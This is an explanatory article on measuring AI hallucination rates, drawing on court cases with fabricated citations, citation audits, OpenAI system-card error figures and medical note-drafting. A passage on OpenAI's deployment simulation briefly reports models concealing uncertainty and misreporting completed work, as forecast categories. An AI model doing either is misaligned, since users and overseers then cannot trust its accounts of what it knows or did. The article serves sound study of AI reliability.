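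Other ways of counting give different totals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 cases in the United Kingdom, including suspected ones. Bryan Garner, who writes about language for the *ABA Journal*, searched Westlaw for decisions with "artificial" and a form of "hallucinate" in the same paragraph, and had found 475 by late July. His search would miss a decision that referred only to "fictitious authorities", as an Australian court did in one of the database's early entries.

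The entries also record what the courts did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers stood by the citations and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In the same month, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and ordered payment of legal fees. The Australian court dismissed the appeal but imposed no penalty.

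More recently, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three filings contained false citations and holdings. Sanctions are a poor measure of how much a model hallucinated, because they depend on what the lawyer did. The judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers largely for standing by the fake cases after others had questioned them.

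### Whether the number of court cases is falling

Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Growing use of AI strengthens this argument. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and fewer cases appear, the number of cases per user has fallen faster than the total.

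But the latest quarters may be incomplete. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, and adding the 712 decisions from December 2025 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. More than 200 older decisions therefore seem to have entered the database late, and the counts for the most recent quarters may also rise. The kinds of error may be changing too. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misreport real ones, opponents and judges will probably notice a smaller share of the errors.

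In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the rate of invented citations fell sharply across successive ChatGPT models, then rose part of the way back. The number of known filings with hallucinated citations grew throughout. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which can offset a lower rate. For example, a model that invents 25% of four citations and one that invents 5% of 20 both produce one fake citation per document, on average.

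Newer models' citations may also be harder to check. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited by more than 500 other decisions. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. A judge is less likely to know these less-cited cases from memory.

Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park found no spike in invalid case citations across millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

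A baseline as high as 6% can hide a real increase. If 2% of the citations in a year's filings come from a model that invents one in 20, and nobody removes the invented ones, the rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The academic audit could detect rises of a few tenths of a point because its baseline was much lower and very stable.

A human error can also look exactly like a hallucination. If a volume number is wrong, readers can't tell from the citation alone whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it. Sobel, Liu and Park point out that a citation with a technical error often still leads readers to the right case, so the 6% is not the share of citations that mislead a court.

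### From a count to a model's error rate

Neither the audit nor the court database gives the error rate of a model. For published papers, the relation is roughly

hallucinated share of references = share that came from a model × share of those that the model invented × share of inventions that nobody removed

The audit estimates only the left-hand side, and very different models could produce the same result. The following calculations use the 0.27% rate for PubMed Central and invented values for the two unknown quantities:

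| References that came from a model | Inventions that nobody removed | Model's rate of invention |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 1.5% |

In the first row, the model invents one in nine of its references, but authors seldom use it and they remove half of the invented references. In the second row, the model invents references one-seventh as often, but authors use it more and check its references less.

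The court database doesn't include a total that could be used to calculate a rate. Dividing 2,334 by the number of all filings would mix AI-assisted documents with ones people wrote without AI, and would count a filing with one fake citation the same as a filing with 20.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate how many filings involve AI by analysing complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. Programs that detect AI-written text were very unreliable for this. Depending on its settings, one program flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

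To calibrate the detectors, the team compared filings from Charlotin's database, used as known examples of AI writing, with filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated what share of new complaints resembled the AI examples more than the older filings. By this measure, over one in three Santa Clara complaints from 2026 appeared to have been written with AI's help, compared with almost none in 2022.

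That is a useful start, but the calibration relies on people whose fake citations a court had noticed. The method may miss AI drafts that a careful lawyer has edited, because the text may look quite different. Calculating an error rate per citation would also require the number of citations that models supplied and the number that lawyers removed before filing. Garner writes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check citations, and that firms have little incentive to publicise a change in their habits.

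### Measurements on ChatGPT conversations

Companies that run chatbots can sample real conversations, which solves the problem of guessing what people ask. OpenAI has published some results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The card for GPT-5 includes a chart of factual errors on ChatGPT "production traffic", meaning prompts from ordinary use, with web browsing turned on. OpenAI's figures are:

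| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5-thinking's 4.5% is far below its 73% on HalluHard without search. The two tests differed in their questions, web access and definition of an error, so the gap does not show how much each difference matters. The figures in the chart imply that GPT-5-thinking made roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 20 contained a major one, so most of its errors were probably minor.

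A low average error rate across all conversations does not rule out a very high rate in one profession, such as law. OpenAI names writing, coding and health among ChatGPT's most common uses. If 1% of conversations were about case law and 40% of the responses in them contained a major error, those errors would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The chart also does not show how many of the errors users noticed.

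Results from different system cards may not be comparable. In a later card, GPT-5-thinking made incorrect claims at a rate of about 1.1%, and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error, according to a summary by the news site AIgazine. The first figure is about a quarter of the one in the earlier card, while the second is about 50% higher. A change in the prompts, the settings, the grading or the model itself could explain these differences. Within the later card, GPT-5.2-thinking did better than GPT-5-thinking on both measures, with 0.8% and 5.8%. An AI model with web access graded the responses, and with rates this low, even a few wrongly flagged errors could account for much of the result.

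In the system card for GPT-5.6, a series released before GPT-6, OpenAI uses a different sample, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI says these prompts are meant to be especially likely to cause hallucinations and do not represent all traffic. On these prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

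A sample of errors that users noticed in an older model can show whether a new model fixes them, but it may also make the new model look better by comparison than it is. Suppose two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On a sample of the older model's errors, the older model would be wrong 100% of the time and the newer one close to 5%, although they are equally reliable overall. The sample also leaves out errors that no user noticed, which could easily include convincing invented references.

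OpenAI also tries to forecast errors before release. In this "deployment simulation", the new model receives the beginning of a real conversation and writes the next reply, and a judge model looks for problems such as fabricated facts or concealed uncertainty. To test the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. The median error across categories was a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 10 per 100,000 replies could mean a real rate of about 7 or 15, and half of the categories had larger errors.

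The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport completed work about 30% less often. It also predicted that some problems would become more common, apparently including fabricated facts. OpenAI does not consider these increases particularly risky, because the overall rate is very low and the judge is less precise for that category. The forecast does not cover what users do with the model's output.

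### Medical errors in practice

The health section of the GPT-5.6 system card reports test scores rather than errors in real consultations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. Answers earn points for meeting a list of criteria. Long answers have more chances to meet them, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. A score of 60.5 does not mean that 39.5% of the answers were false, or show how many patients received bad advice.

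Counting such patients would be much harder than counting court cases. A court decision usually identifies the false citation, and anyone can look it up. Zhao and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent of a citation index for factual claims in clinical notes. A patient who puts off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's answer may never mention the chatbot, and the illness might have worsened anyway.

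Incident reports could still show what kinds of harm occur and which products need urgent attention. They could not give an error rate, because they include an error only if someone recognises it, connects it to the AI system and reports it, and the number of uses is usually unknown. Surveys like Kim and colleagues' questionnaire for clinicians and researchers also cover only the errors respondents noticed.

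A hospital that uses AI to draft consultation notes could measure the rate more directly. It could have clinicians compare a random sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations, then check which errors remained in the notes doctors signed. This would give the product's error rate and the share of errors caught, for the patients the hospital treats. Finding out whether the remaining errors harmed anyone would require following the patients' later care.
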